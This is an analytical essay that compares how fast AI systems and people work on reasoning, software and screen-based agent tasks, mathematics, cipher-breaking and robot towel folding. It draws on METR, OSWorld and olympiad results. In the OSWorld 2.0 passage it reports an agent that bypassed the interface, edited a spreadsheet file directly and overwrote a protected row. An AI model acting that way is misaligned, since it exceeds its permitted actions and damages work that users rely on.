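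Hu and Wang tested the first objection with two sizes of GPT-OSS, three effort settings and six kinds of problem. The correlation with human times hardly changed with effort, and between the kinds of problem it stayed at about 0.89. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the effort setting barely changed how much the models wrote on some tasks, including arithmetic. More convincingly, sums with more digits, more numbers or a carry produced longer reasoning than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons. Carrying reliably slowed people down when the sums were in digits but not when they were in words. The larger model's token counts had the same pattern, which a mere habit of writing at length wouldn't produce.

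There is reasonable evidence that models write longer reasoning for harder problems, at least on short problems. But the text may be a poor record of the model's computation. MIT News reports that the reasoning often contains errors and nonsense even when the answer is right, which led the researchers to suspect that much of the computation happens in a form other than language.

### How much faster text could become

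If the words a model writes while reasoning are only a loose record of its computation, it might need far fewer of them. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern (2025), lists this among ten ways to speed up language models. Gwern starts from a test in which Cerebras hardware ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern wouldn't be surprised if all the improvements combined let the same task finish in 10 milliseconds, 150 times faster.

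Engineers could speed up the hardware by running chips at higher clock speeds with better cooling, building chips for a single model, or computing with light instead of electric currents. If the chip carries out the same calculation, the answers needn't get worse. But chips built for a single model are less flexible. The Taalas chip, for example, runs only the model built into it, apart from limited adjustments (CNX Software, 2026), so its owner would have to buy a new chip to switch to a better model a few months later.

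Other improvements shrink the model. Engineers can store its weights less precisely, remove some of them, merge several layers into one wide layer, or train a small model to imitate a large one (distillation). Any of these can make the model lose knowledge or skill. For example, merging layers reduces the number of sequential steps in each pass, but Erdil objected that networks with fewer layers give worse output.

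Gwern would also shorten the reasoning by cutting unnecessary branches, using terser wording and a larger vocabulary, and eventually training the model to do in a few passes what it used to write out. But some of the text that looks wasteful may be necessary. GPT-6 Astra loses 14 points when it goes from maximum to low effort, although training a model to reason briefly should lower its score less than cutting its reasoning short. Distillation carries a related risk. In earlier work that Hu and Wang cite, small models trained to copy a larger model's reasoning still wrote long texts, but the correlation between their token counts and human times fell from 0.64 to 0.34. The drop suggests that the small models learned what reasoning looks like better than they learned where more effort was needed, though it doesn't measure accuracy.

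A model can also stop computing early when the answer seems clear, which saves time on easy problems but risks mistakes on ones that only look easy. Changing the task could save time too. Gwern imagines a programming language built for fast generation, with libraries so large that a few tokens are enough for a whole program. Models would at first have very few examples to learn from, and people would find the programs hard to check.

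Gwern suggests recovering some of the lost quality by running ten fast copies at once and having another copy pick the best answer. Together they might match a model ten times as large. This works well when answers are easy to check, as with a program that has to pass a set of tests. For a question such as which experiment to run next, picking the best of ten proposals may be as hard as writing a good one.

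Later developments support Gwern's general point that text generation was far from its limits. GPT-5.6 Sol became up to 14 times faster with no change to the model. The Taalas chip is 11 times faster than the system in Gwern's example, but its model has about a ninth as many parameters, so it is weaker evidence of how fast a capable model could run.

The estimate of 10 milliseconds is much more speculative. At 1,500 tokens a second, a task that takes 1.5 seconds involves at most 2,250 tokens. Even the Taalas chip would need 132 milliseconds to generate that many, and in 10 milliseconds it could generate only 170. To reach Gwern's figure at that speed, the reasoning and the finished program would have to fit into a thirteenth of the text, and a chip would have to run a much larger model just as fast. Gwern assumes that the various savings multiply, but several of them remove the same waste.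 For instance, a model that already answers in a few passes gains little from shorter wording.

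## Software work and screen work by AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model reads the state of the task and writes an instruction, such as a command to run or a place on the screen to click. The other software carries out the instruction and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next one. Each pass through the loop is a step, so the agent's total time is the number of steps multiplied by the average time per step. Writing tokens faster shortens only part of each step.

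Agents that write software are usually faster than people on the tasks they complete, while agents that operate a computer through screenshots and clicks have been much slower. The same models do both kinds of work, but each step achieves far more in software. One command can create a file of code or run a hundred tests, whereas one click may only open a menu.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of software agents is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time, with length measured by how long a human expert takes.

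METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It runs the agent six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the agent's horizon is *h* hours, the predicted chance of success is 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 and *b* is 1, the agent would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

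That formula doesn't include the agent's own running time. If one agent took ten minutes on a two-hour task and another took ten hours, they would have the same horizon as long as both stayed within the test's time limit.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of 228 tasks, METR later estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and a doubling time of 89 days since 2024. By May 2026 it was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Horizons measure the difficulty of the tasks that agents can do, so they could have grown this much without agents becoming any faster.

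### How fast software agents are

METR says agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions. A person writes some code, runs it, looks something up and revises, while an agent can often write the whole program in one go. Many agents also write code much faster than people. METR doesn't publish exact times because they depend on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

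Some of these tasks take people hours, so this is useful evidence about core reasoning. But METR's comparison favours the agents in some ways. It leaves out the time agents spend on tasks they fail. The people are also new to each project, like new employees, and METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would take in a normal job. The human times for the longest tasks are often guesses, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more.

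For office work more generally, OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 70.9% of well-specified tasks from 44 occupations, at 11 times their speed (Buntz, 2025, *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*). The professionals did better work on the other 29%, so the speed ratio doesn't apply to those tasks.

Companies that use agents also describe them as fast. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), developers said that an agent that takes five minutes is still more than ten times faster than assigning the task to a colleague, especially when a team is short of staff. Much of that gain may come from not having to wait until the colleague is free, rather than from the agent working faster. Developers named delay as their biggest problem for agents that have to keep up with a person in real time, as in a spoken conversation.

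### Short and long time budgets

An agent that is faster on a two-hour task may still be slower on one that takes a week. METR tested a similar question in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a program run faster without changing its results. Sixty-one experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. A score of 0 meant no improvement on the starting solution, and 1 meant matching a strong solution that METR had prepared. Agents could split their time into several short runs and keep the best result.

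| Total time per problem | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 hours | The best agents scored four times as high as the experts |
| 8 hours | The experts scored slightly higher than the best agents |
| 32 hours | The experts scored twice as high as the best agents |

The experts' 32-hour result was the best of several eight-hour attempts. The agents could write and test a solution more than ten times faster than the experts, but they gained less from additional hours, much as chess programs once did at correspondence pace. The agents' speed ratio was therefore above 1 at the standard an expert reached in two hours, but at the standard experts reached with 32 hours it was below 1, or undefined because the agents never reached that standard.

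Newer models can do much longer tasks. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, has a horizon of about an hour on METR's current tasks, which include some from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 came out nine months later, and its horizon is more than five times as long. This suggests that experts now need more time to overtake agents. But a horizon can't show how much time experts need, because it measures whether an agent finishes a task, not how much better its solution would get with another day of work.

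### Research tasks at OpenAI

AI companies have begun to measure agents on their own researchers' work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up under the same title estimated how often agents complete such tasks on their own. Success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

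The rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those that involved launching one and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks and 43% of those that involved building research infrastructure. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

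Like time horizons, these figures measure difficulty in human hours, so they don't show how long the agents took. OpenAI's running-time figures are totals across agents. In August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Infobae reports that by October each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, which is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents working around the clock. Those agents could be doing the work of many people or very few, depending on how fast they are and how much of their output is usable.

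The researchers seem to find agents useful. In an internal poll, 27 of 28 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. But they also said agents lack research taste and produce sloppy work that needs close review. OpenAI found that people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the first seven months of 2026. When an agent gets stuck overnight and nobody answers until morning, its speed hardly affects when the task is done.

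### Why a fast agent may not make its user fast

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from projects they had worked on for years, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI tools on each one. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

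The slowdown could occur even with a fast agent. Suppose a task takes a developer two hours by hand, and an agent finishes its attempt in 20 minutes, six times as fast. The developer spends 10 minutes describing the task, 20 minutes waiting and 30 minutes checking the result. Half the time the result is unusable and the developer does the task by hand, which adds an average of 60 minutes. The average total is 10 + 20 + 30 + 60 minutes, or two hours, so the agent saves no time.

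An infinitely fast agent would save only the 20 minutes of waiting. Raising its success rate from 50% to 90% would save 48 minutes, because the developer would have to redo fewer tasks. Developers who know their code well stand to lose the most time by checking someone else's work on it, since they could have made the changes quickly themselves.

METR later found a different result with newer models. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), AI now speeds developers up materially, but this kind of trial no longer gives reliable numbers. Some developers refused to take part, or held back certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk doing it without AI. The trial therefore missed some of the tasks on which AI helps most, so the true gain was probably larger than the measured one.

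Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes the time per task misleading. If a developer starts four agents and checks their results in turn, each task may take longer from start to finish than it used to, even though the developer completes more tasks in a day.

### Operating a computer by screenshots and clicks

In software work, agents seem to be faster than people on most tasks almost as soon as they can do them. In screen work, there has clearly been a stage when agents could do tasks but took longer than people. The standard test of screen work is OSWorld, which has 369 short tasks in ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The median task takes a person 112 seconds, according to *OS-Omni* (2026), a newer test of the same kind.

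*OSWorld-Human* (Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang, 2025) was the first detailed study of how long agents take on these tasks. In one example, an agent took 12 minutes to double-space two paragraphs. A typical user should need less than 30 seconds, so the agent's speed ratio was below about 0.04.

The researchers timed the stages of each step on 37 of the tasks, using an open-source agent called Agent S2 with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as its main model. The agent retrieves instructions for similar tasks once, at the start. In each step, it then takes a screenshot, and the main model plans what to do next, such as opening the paragraph menu. A smaller model finds the menu's coordinates in the screenshot, and the agent clicks there. The agent then takes another screenshot, and the main model checks whether the click worked.

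The table gives the average shares for two tasks in a word processor and applies them to the 12-minute edit as an illustration. The published shares add up to slightly less than 100%.

| Stage | Share of total time | Time in a 12-minute task |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving instructions | 1.5% | 11 seconds |
| Taking screenshots | 1.3% | 9 seconds |
| Planning | 51.5% | 6 minutes 11 seconds |
| Finding coordinates | 3.1% | 22 seconds |
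| Clicking and typing | 1.7% | 12 seconds |
| Reflecting | 39.6% | 4 minutes 45 seconds |

Across all the programs tested, planning and reflection made up 75% to 94% of the delay. Most of that time went to reading input rather than writing output. At each step, the agent sends the main model its whole history, including every earlier screenshot, plan and reflection, which the model must process before writing anything. Steps late in a task can therefore take three times as long as those at the start. One task that reached the 50-step limit took over 40 minutes.

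Because steps get slower as a task goes on, unnecessary steps add a disproportionate amount of time. Suppose the first of 50 steps takes 10 seconds, the last takes 30, and the time grows evenly in between. All 50 take about 1,000 seconds, but the first 25 take only 372, so an agent that finished the task in 25 steps would save almost two-thirds of the time.

Abhyankar and colleagues worked out the shortest path for each task by hand and found that leading agents took 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps as necessary. For the upper figure, the shortest path counts several actions taken after one look at the screen as a single step. For example, a person can click on a spreadsheet cell, type a formula and press Enter without looking again. The average spreadsheet task takes 13.6 actions but only 5.9 looks. Extra steps explain a factor of 2.7 at most, while the agent that edited the two paragraphs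 was at least 24 times slower than a user, mostly because of the time it spent on each step.

### Fixed delays and moving screens

The same model would probably look much faster if it could edit the document with a command. *cua-speedrun* (2026) timed individual actions in two common test systems and found that some of the delay in screen work comes from the system around the model. In one, Gym-Anything, a click takes 2.8 seconds from the command to the next screenshot, before the model does any thinking. Fixed waits account for 2.1 seconds of this, and sending the click takes 0.15 seconds.

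On the tasks in *OS-Omni*, people took an average of 201 seconds and 68 steps, or about 3 seconds per step. To match that pace, an agent that performs one action per step and loses 2.8 seconds to the delay each time would have to read the screen and decide what to do in 0.2 seconds. To keep up, it needs either a faster connection to the computer or several actions in each step.

Slowness can also make a task impossible. In *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a harder successor to OSWorld by the XLANG Lab and collaborators, one task involves booking a hotel on a website where an advertisement drifts across the page. By the time the agent has seen the ad's close button and worked out where to click, the button has moved. A person can close the ad easily. Giving the agent more time wouldn't help, because it has to click before the button moves.

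This is one reason the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for agents less well in screen work than in software work. Of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people under half an hour, 44% were hard for agents and only 11% were easy.

### Has screen work reached parity?

Agents now do short screen tasks more accurately than people. In the original OSWorld study, people completed 72% of the tasks correctly and the best model completed 12%. By July 2026, leading agents scored above 85% on a corrected version of the test, according to *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026).

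As recently as March 2026, though, *OSExpert* found that agents took about 5 to 50 times as long as human experts on more specialised tasks. OpenAI's Computer-Use-Preview spent 240 to 361 seconds on tasks that experts finished in 11 to 48. It also failed nearly all of them, so its times mostly measure how long it took to give up and can't be used to calculate a speed ratio.

The 108 tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* are much longer, taking a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. A typical task is filing an expense claim, which requires reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank records and filling in a form, possibly while new instructions arrive. Each task has about 27 checks. Under strict scoring, an agent succeeds only if it passes every check, while partial scoring gives credit for the checks it passes.

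In the original tests, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.8, with a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. Letting it perform several actions in each step cut its average from 191 steps to 103 and raised its strict score by two points. The original tests also inserted a three-second pause after every action, so Claude Opus 4.7, which took 318 single actions per task, spent 16 minutes of each task on pauses.

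Some agents save time on screen work by avoiding the screen. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, files and direct connections to programs. It needed only 95 steps per task, but this method sometimes damaged the result. In one task, it was supposed to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet, but it edited the underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row.

The newest published timings come from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch post for that model. In simulations of how long agents would take on OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra took about 40 minutes per task and had a partial score of 72.6%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

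| Work | Person's time | Agent's time | Person's time divided by agent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-spacing two paragraphs, Agent S2 (2025) | Under 30 seconds | 12 minutes | Below 0.04 |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 1.6 hours (median) | About 75 minutes | 1.3, at lower quality |
| OSWorld 2.0, GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 1.6 hours (median) | About 40 minutes | 2.4, at lower quality |

The last two rows aren't true speed ratios, partly because OpenAI used only the tasks that work without internet access, while the human median covers all of them. The larger problem is that the work contains mistakes. A partial score of 72.6% means that roughly 7 of the 27 checks fail on an average task, and someone would still have to correct an expense claim with seven mistakes. GPT-6 Astra is 56 minutes faster than the median person, so it saves time only if finding and fixing its mistakes takes less than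 56 minutes.

Strict scores are still low. Steel.dev, a website that tracks results on the test, lists 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and grading. The best strict score without such changes is 32%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. The agents don't fully complete most of these tasks, so no speed ratio can be calculated for finished work on them.

Agents may be close to human speed on short tasks, but probably only if they waste few steps. If GPT-6 Astra takes about 95 steps per long task, as GPT-5.5 did, each step lasts about 25 seconds. At that pace, it could take only four or five steps in the 112 seconds a person needs for a typical OSWorld task. When actions are grouped, the shortest paths that Abhyankar and colleagues found average three to nine steps, depending on the program. Steps early in a task are also quicker, which would help.

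Agents are wasting fewer steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires exploring unfamiliar games. With improvements to the surrounding software, it also completes tasks on websites 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents don't yet match people's speed at equal quality across screen work as a whole. But in little more than a year, they have gone from taking at least 24 times as long as a person on a simple edit to finishing most of a long task in less than half the time a person takes.

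## Mathematics and code-breaking

Speed is easier to compare in mathematics than in office work, because experts can agree on whether a proof is right. In contests, people and machines can also work on the same problems under the same time limit, which shows fairly precisely when machines caught up. Research problems are harder to use, because if nobody had solved a problem before an AI did, there is no human time to compare with the machine's.

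### The International Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students in which each country enters a team of six. The top half of the contestants win medals, and about 8% win gold (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Contestants have two sessions of 4.5 hours to solve six problems, each worth seven points, so a perfect score is 42.

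Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced the first medal-level result by AI, achieved by two specialised systems. According to ZME Science's *DeepMind AI matches top students in solving math olympiad problems*, AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in under 20 seconds, while AlphaProof solved three of the other five problems over three days. Together they scored 28 points. The minimum for gold that year was 29 (Quach, 2024, *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest*).

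A student who scored 28 had at most nine hours, and AlphaProof took 72 hours, so the speed ratio at that standard was at most 0.125. In geometry, though, the machine was much faster. A student who divides a session equally among three problems spends 90 minutes on each, which is 270 times the machine's 20 seconds.

AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step, and learned from the attempts that passed. *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* reports that, for the hardest problems, it generated a huge number of variants and trained on them before returning to the original, which is one reason it needed days. People also had to translate the problems into Lean first.

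A year later, a version of Google's Gemini solved five of the six problems within the time limit and scored 35 points, according to Maginative's *Gemini with Deep Think achieves gold at International Math Olympiad* (2025). It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. The Decoder reports that the model had no outside tools and followed several lines of reasoning in parallel before answering. OpenAI's model solved the same five problems, according to Willison's *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both scores were high enough for gold, but Dawn reports that five students had perfect scores.

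The machines' time therefore fell from three days to nine hours or less, while their score rose by seven points. We know only that the 2025 systems finished within the limit, not exactly how long they took, so we can't calculate a ratio for that year. Still, in a single year machines went from winning their first medal, at an eighth of human speed or less, to winning gold within the contest's time limit. In chess, PCs once needed 50 times as long as a champion, and they took about nine years to catch up.

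The 2025 result is weaker evidence about the speed of a single line of reasoning. A time limit restricts how long a system can run but not how many chips it can use, and Gemini's parallel reasoning uses more chips to do more work in the same time. The ordinary version of the model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved only 31.5% of the problems, according to The Decoder.

In 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores for their models. Only seven of the 666 human contestants earned one, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly*. The scores show that the models' answers had improved, but not whether the models had become faster.

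### Research problems

Later that year, AI systems solved several problems that experts had tried and failed to solve. One was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which dates from 2008 and concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. It implies that on most inputs, a quantum computer can't solve a problem with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs.

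The startup Physical Superintelligence put several instances of an unreleased Anthropic model to work on the conjecture. According to Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026), the instances completed a proof during the third day, so the run took between 48 and 72 hours. The AI also wrote the first draft of the paper and the Lean version of the proof. David Turturean built the system, gave it the problem and checked the results, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026).

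A similar example from code-breaking involves HAWK, a method for signing digital messages that was designed to resist attacks by quantum computers. It was a candidate for a US standard and had survived two years of expert review. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

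The most famous result is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 conjecture about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026 after months of work with the company's model Claude. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi reports that Alpöge's timeline runs from a related OpenAI result on 6 October to a proof of a more general version on 16 November. Those 41 days include Alpöge's own thinking and any breaks, so they don't show how long Claude was running.

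Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how the two divided the work. Alpöge started from an argument that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a counterpart of the hypothesis in an easier area of mathematics. That argument depended on a calculus technique that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge proposed replacing the technique with a chain of mathematical transformations, after seeing related ideas work in a simplified setting. Claude then worked out how long the chain had to be and supplied other crucial steps. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and acknowledged that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

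### Years open and hours of work

Dividing the time a problem had been open by the time the AI took doesn't measure how much faster the AI is than people, because the years a problem stays open aren't years that somebody spends working on it. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture was open for 18 years and the AI took at most three days, a ratio of about 2,200. For the Riemann hypothesis, 167 years against 41 days gives a ratio of about 1,500.

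Aaronson (2019), in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, gives some idea of how little time a famous expert may spend on an open problem. Several specialists had tried the conjecture, and Aaronson had persuaded the mathematician Terence Tao to spend "an hour or two" on it. In the same post, Aaronson announced a proof by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein, but the question remained open. Nobody seems to have added up the hours they all spent.

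Even the Riemann hypothesis may have received less total work than its fame suggests. Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math*, which is about an earlier and more limited result by Claude, says that most serious mathematicians would never attempt the problem because they would expect to waste their time.

Failed attempts can set a lower limit on how long a person would need to solve a problem. Suppose an expert worked on the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture for 1,000 hours without proving it. An AI that proved it in 72 hours would be at least 14 times as fast as that expert on that problem. But the comparison is fair only if both could use the same earlier mathematics. According to Infobae, four researchers at Stanford proved an important special case in August 2026, three months before the full proof. Alpöge likewise had OpenAI's October result to build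 on. Someone who tried either problem ten years earlier had less to work with.

We may still get a human time for proving the Riemann hypothesis. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof without help from AI, which mathematicians are still examining. According to thezvi, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. If the proof is correct, the time he spent on it could serve as a human baseline, though one based on a single, very unusual person.

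### Physics calculations

Some research problems come with estimates of how long people take to solve them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts. Each has a definite answer that is hard to guess. A typical problem would take a leading expert in its area about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring areas considerably longer.

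One problem is about a simplified model of a black hole. The solver has to find a paper that deals with a similar case in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program to solve them. An author of that paper took about a day. Chandra and colleagues estimated that the few other people with the right skills would have needed several days. GPT-6 Astra solved it for $1.78.

With access to the web, Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems. The researchers at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked, they found that the mistakes were in the experts' solutions. Its answers were therefore at least as good as the experts'.

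Chandra and colleagues stopped most tasks after eight hours, so Astra was no slower than an expert who needed a full working day. Its token count suggests it was much faster. The table's estimates come from dividing each agent's total output by the 50 problems and assuming that every agent writes 50 tokens a second, which is close to Astra's usual speed.

| Agent | Problems solved | Output tokens per problem | Writing time at 50 tokens a second |
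|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 18,400 | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 143,000 | 48 minutes |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 115,200 | 38 minutes |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 460,400 | 2 hours 33 minutes |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 193,800 | 1 hour 5 minutes |

These figures leave out the time spent reading, searching the web and running programs. Another test, *FrontierPhysics* (2026), measured how long agents took on larger physics tasks. At its maximum effort setting, Astra averaged 1 hour 44 minutes and $26.91 per task. If time rises in proportion to cost, the problems in *TheoPhysEval*, at $2.33 each, would take about nine minutes. Some need much more computing than others. One requires a simulation of air or water flowing over a plate, which takes just as long whether a person or an agent starts it. But even if everything else took Astra ten times as long as writing, it would finish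 an average problem in a little over an hour.

The table also shows that a better model can be faster. DeepSeek's model wrote 25 times as many tokens as Astra but solved only a little more than half as many problems.

Before a physicist can do a calculation with a definite answer, someone has to choose a theory, ask a good question about it and turn the question into something to calculate. In the experience of Chandra and colleagues, agents are worse at this earlier work. They tend to propose uninteresting problems, and when a problem proves too hard, they don't readily switch to an easier one that is just as interesting.

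### A cipher from 1809

In 1809, Napoleon's stepson sent a French commander a letter in cipher about the positions of French and allied troops. No one had published a complete reading of it before September 2026, when Carter Church, an AI engineer, gave a scan to GPT-6 Astra, which solved it in six hours.

Astra had to transcribe about 1,300 signs from a poor image before it could start on the code. According to Live Science's *AI decodes 217-year-old secret letter ordered by Napoleon*, the code used 155 different signs, with several for each common letter of the alphabet, which makes it harder to identify letters by how often they appear. Astra searched the web and found a partial key by the historian Daniel Tant, which nobody had connected with this document. The key gave the meanings of 33 signs, which made up about a third of the text. Astra then wrote a program to help work out the rest.

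The letter had gone unread for 217 years largely because deciphering it was tedious. The Straits Times' *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (2026) reports that the work could have taken weeks without digital tools, and quotes Church explaining that historians usually have more important problems to solve. If "weeks" means at least two 40-hour working weeks, Astra's speed ratio was at least 13. This is a rough figure because nobody timed a person deciphering this letter.

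The six hours also include only the model's running time. Geo News' *Napoleon's secret letter remained unsolved for 217 years, AI cracked it* (2026) reports that Church worked on the project over a few evenings. If he spent nine hours on it, the project took 15 hours of human and machine time, and the ratio falls to about 5. Diario de Avisos' *Una IA descifra una carta secreta de 217 años* reports that the same model deciphered a German army message from 1941 in ten hours, so its success with the letter wasn't a one-off.

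### Many attempts at once

Most of these problems have answers that are much easier to check than to find. A wrong key to a cipher produces nonsense, and the proof checker Lean rejects a proof with a gap in it. This lets a company run many attempts in parallel and keep whichever one succeeds, which shortens the wait even if no single attempt gets faster.

Suppose an AI takes ten hours to attempt a proof of a theorem and succeeds 2% of the time. A single copy making one attempt after another needs 50 attempts on average, or 500 hours. If 200 copies each make one independent attempt at the same time, the chance that at least one succeeds within ten hours is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. The wait is a fiftieth as long, although each copy thinks at the same speed and the total work rises to 2,000 hours.

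Without automatic checking, much of this advantage disappears. An expert who needed a day to read each of the 200 attempts could take most of a year to find the correct one. Lean checks proofs with a small program called a kernel, which verifies each step using basic logical rules. According to the Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so that a mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the others. A person still has to confirm that the statement in Lean is the intended theorem, but that statement is far shorter than the proof.

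Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was 17 million lines of Lean, and the checkers confirmed it within a day. Its length suggests that many copies of Claude worked on it at once. At ten tokens a line, the proof would be 170 million tokens long. Unless other software generated part of the code, a single copy writing 62 tokens a second, the speed of Claude Fable 5.1, would need 32 days to write it, even without pauses or mistakes.

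The cost of the attack on HAWK also points to parallel work. The attack cost $100,000 over 60 hours, or about $1,700 an hour, whereas one GPT-6 Astra agent in *FrontierPhysics* cost about $16 an hour. At that price, the budget would pay for about 100 agents running at once, or about 20 if Claude Mythos Preview cost five times as much to run. In 60 hours, 20 to 100 agents would do 1,200 to 6,000 hours of work, which would take a person working 2,000 hours a year between seven months and three years. On these rough numbers, the AI may have spent about as many hours on HAWK as one full-time expert could have spent during the two-year review. If so, most of its apparent speed would come from the number of copies.

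Extra copies can't make the wait shorter than the time one successful attempt takes. In the example with 200 copies, a million copies would still need ten hours. Extra copies also help little when the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially.

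## Folding laundry with robots

Robots fold towels much faster than they did in 2010, when one first folded unfamiliar towels reliably. As of 2026, though, robots that fold with arms and grippers still seem slower than people.

### From 25 minutes to 25 seconds

Jeremy Maitin-Shepard and Pieter Abbeel's group at the University of California, Berkeley, programmed the 2010 robot, a two-armed PR2 about the size of a person. It folded all 50 towels it was given one at a time, and then a pile of five, according to IEEE Spectrum's *PR2 does the impossible, folds towels*. A reader's comment under Boing Boing's *Robot folds laundry* (2010) gives the average from the team's paper as 1,478 seconds per towel, or about 25 minutes. The team's video runs at 50 times real speed, according to Torrone's *Towel folding robot*, so an average fold takes half a minute on screen. Abbeel eventually cut the time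 from 20 minutes to a minute and a half, according to MPR News' *The fastest ever laundry-folding robot is here*.

The robot in *SpeedFolding* (Avigal, Berscheid and colleagues, 2022) folded 30 to 40 garments an hour, compared with 3 to 6 for earlier systems. It has two arms and an overhead camera. A neural network uses the camera image to select an action, such as flinging the crumpled garment out flat, dragging it across the table or moving a sleeve. The robot repeats this until the network classifies the garment as smooth enough, then folds it along lines set by the user. The standard method took 109 seconds to fold a T-shirt used in training and succeeded in 93% of trials. With an unfamiliar T-shirt, it took 141 seconds and succeeded in 80%.

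Most of the later figures come from the companies that make the robots. In August 2025, the company Figure released a video of its humanoid robot folding six towels in about 22 seconds each, according to The Express Tribune's *AI-powered humanoids edge closer to household chores* (2025). Figure's *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry* describes the robot picking towels from a mixed pile and putting back extras, but gives no success rate. In September 2026, Financial News' *Optimizing a Chinese Robot with AI Cuts Clothing-Folding Time by 25 Seconds* (2026) reported that the company XYZ had cut its time per garment from about 50 seconds to about 25, with a 96% success rate. The folds were reportedly about as neat as before, though XYZ was still planning how to measure neatness.

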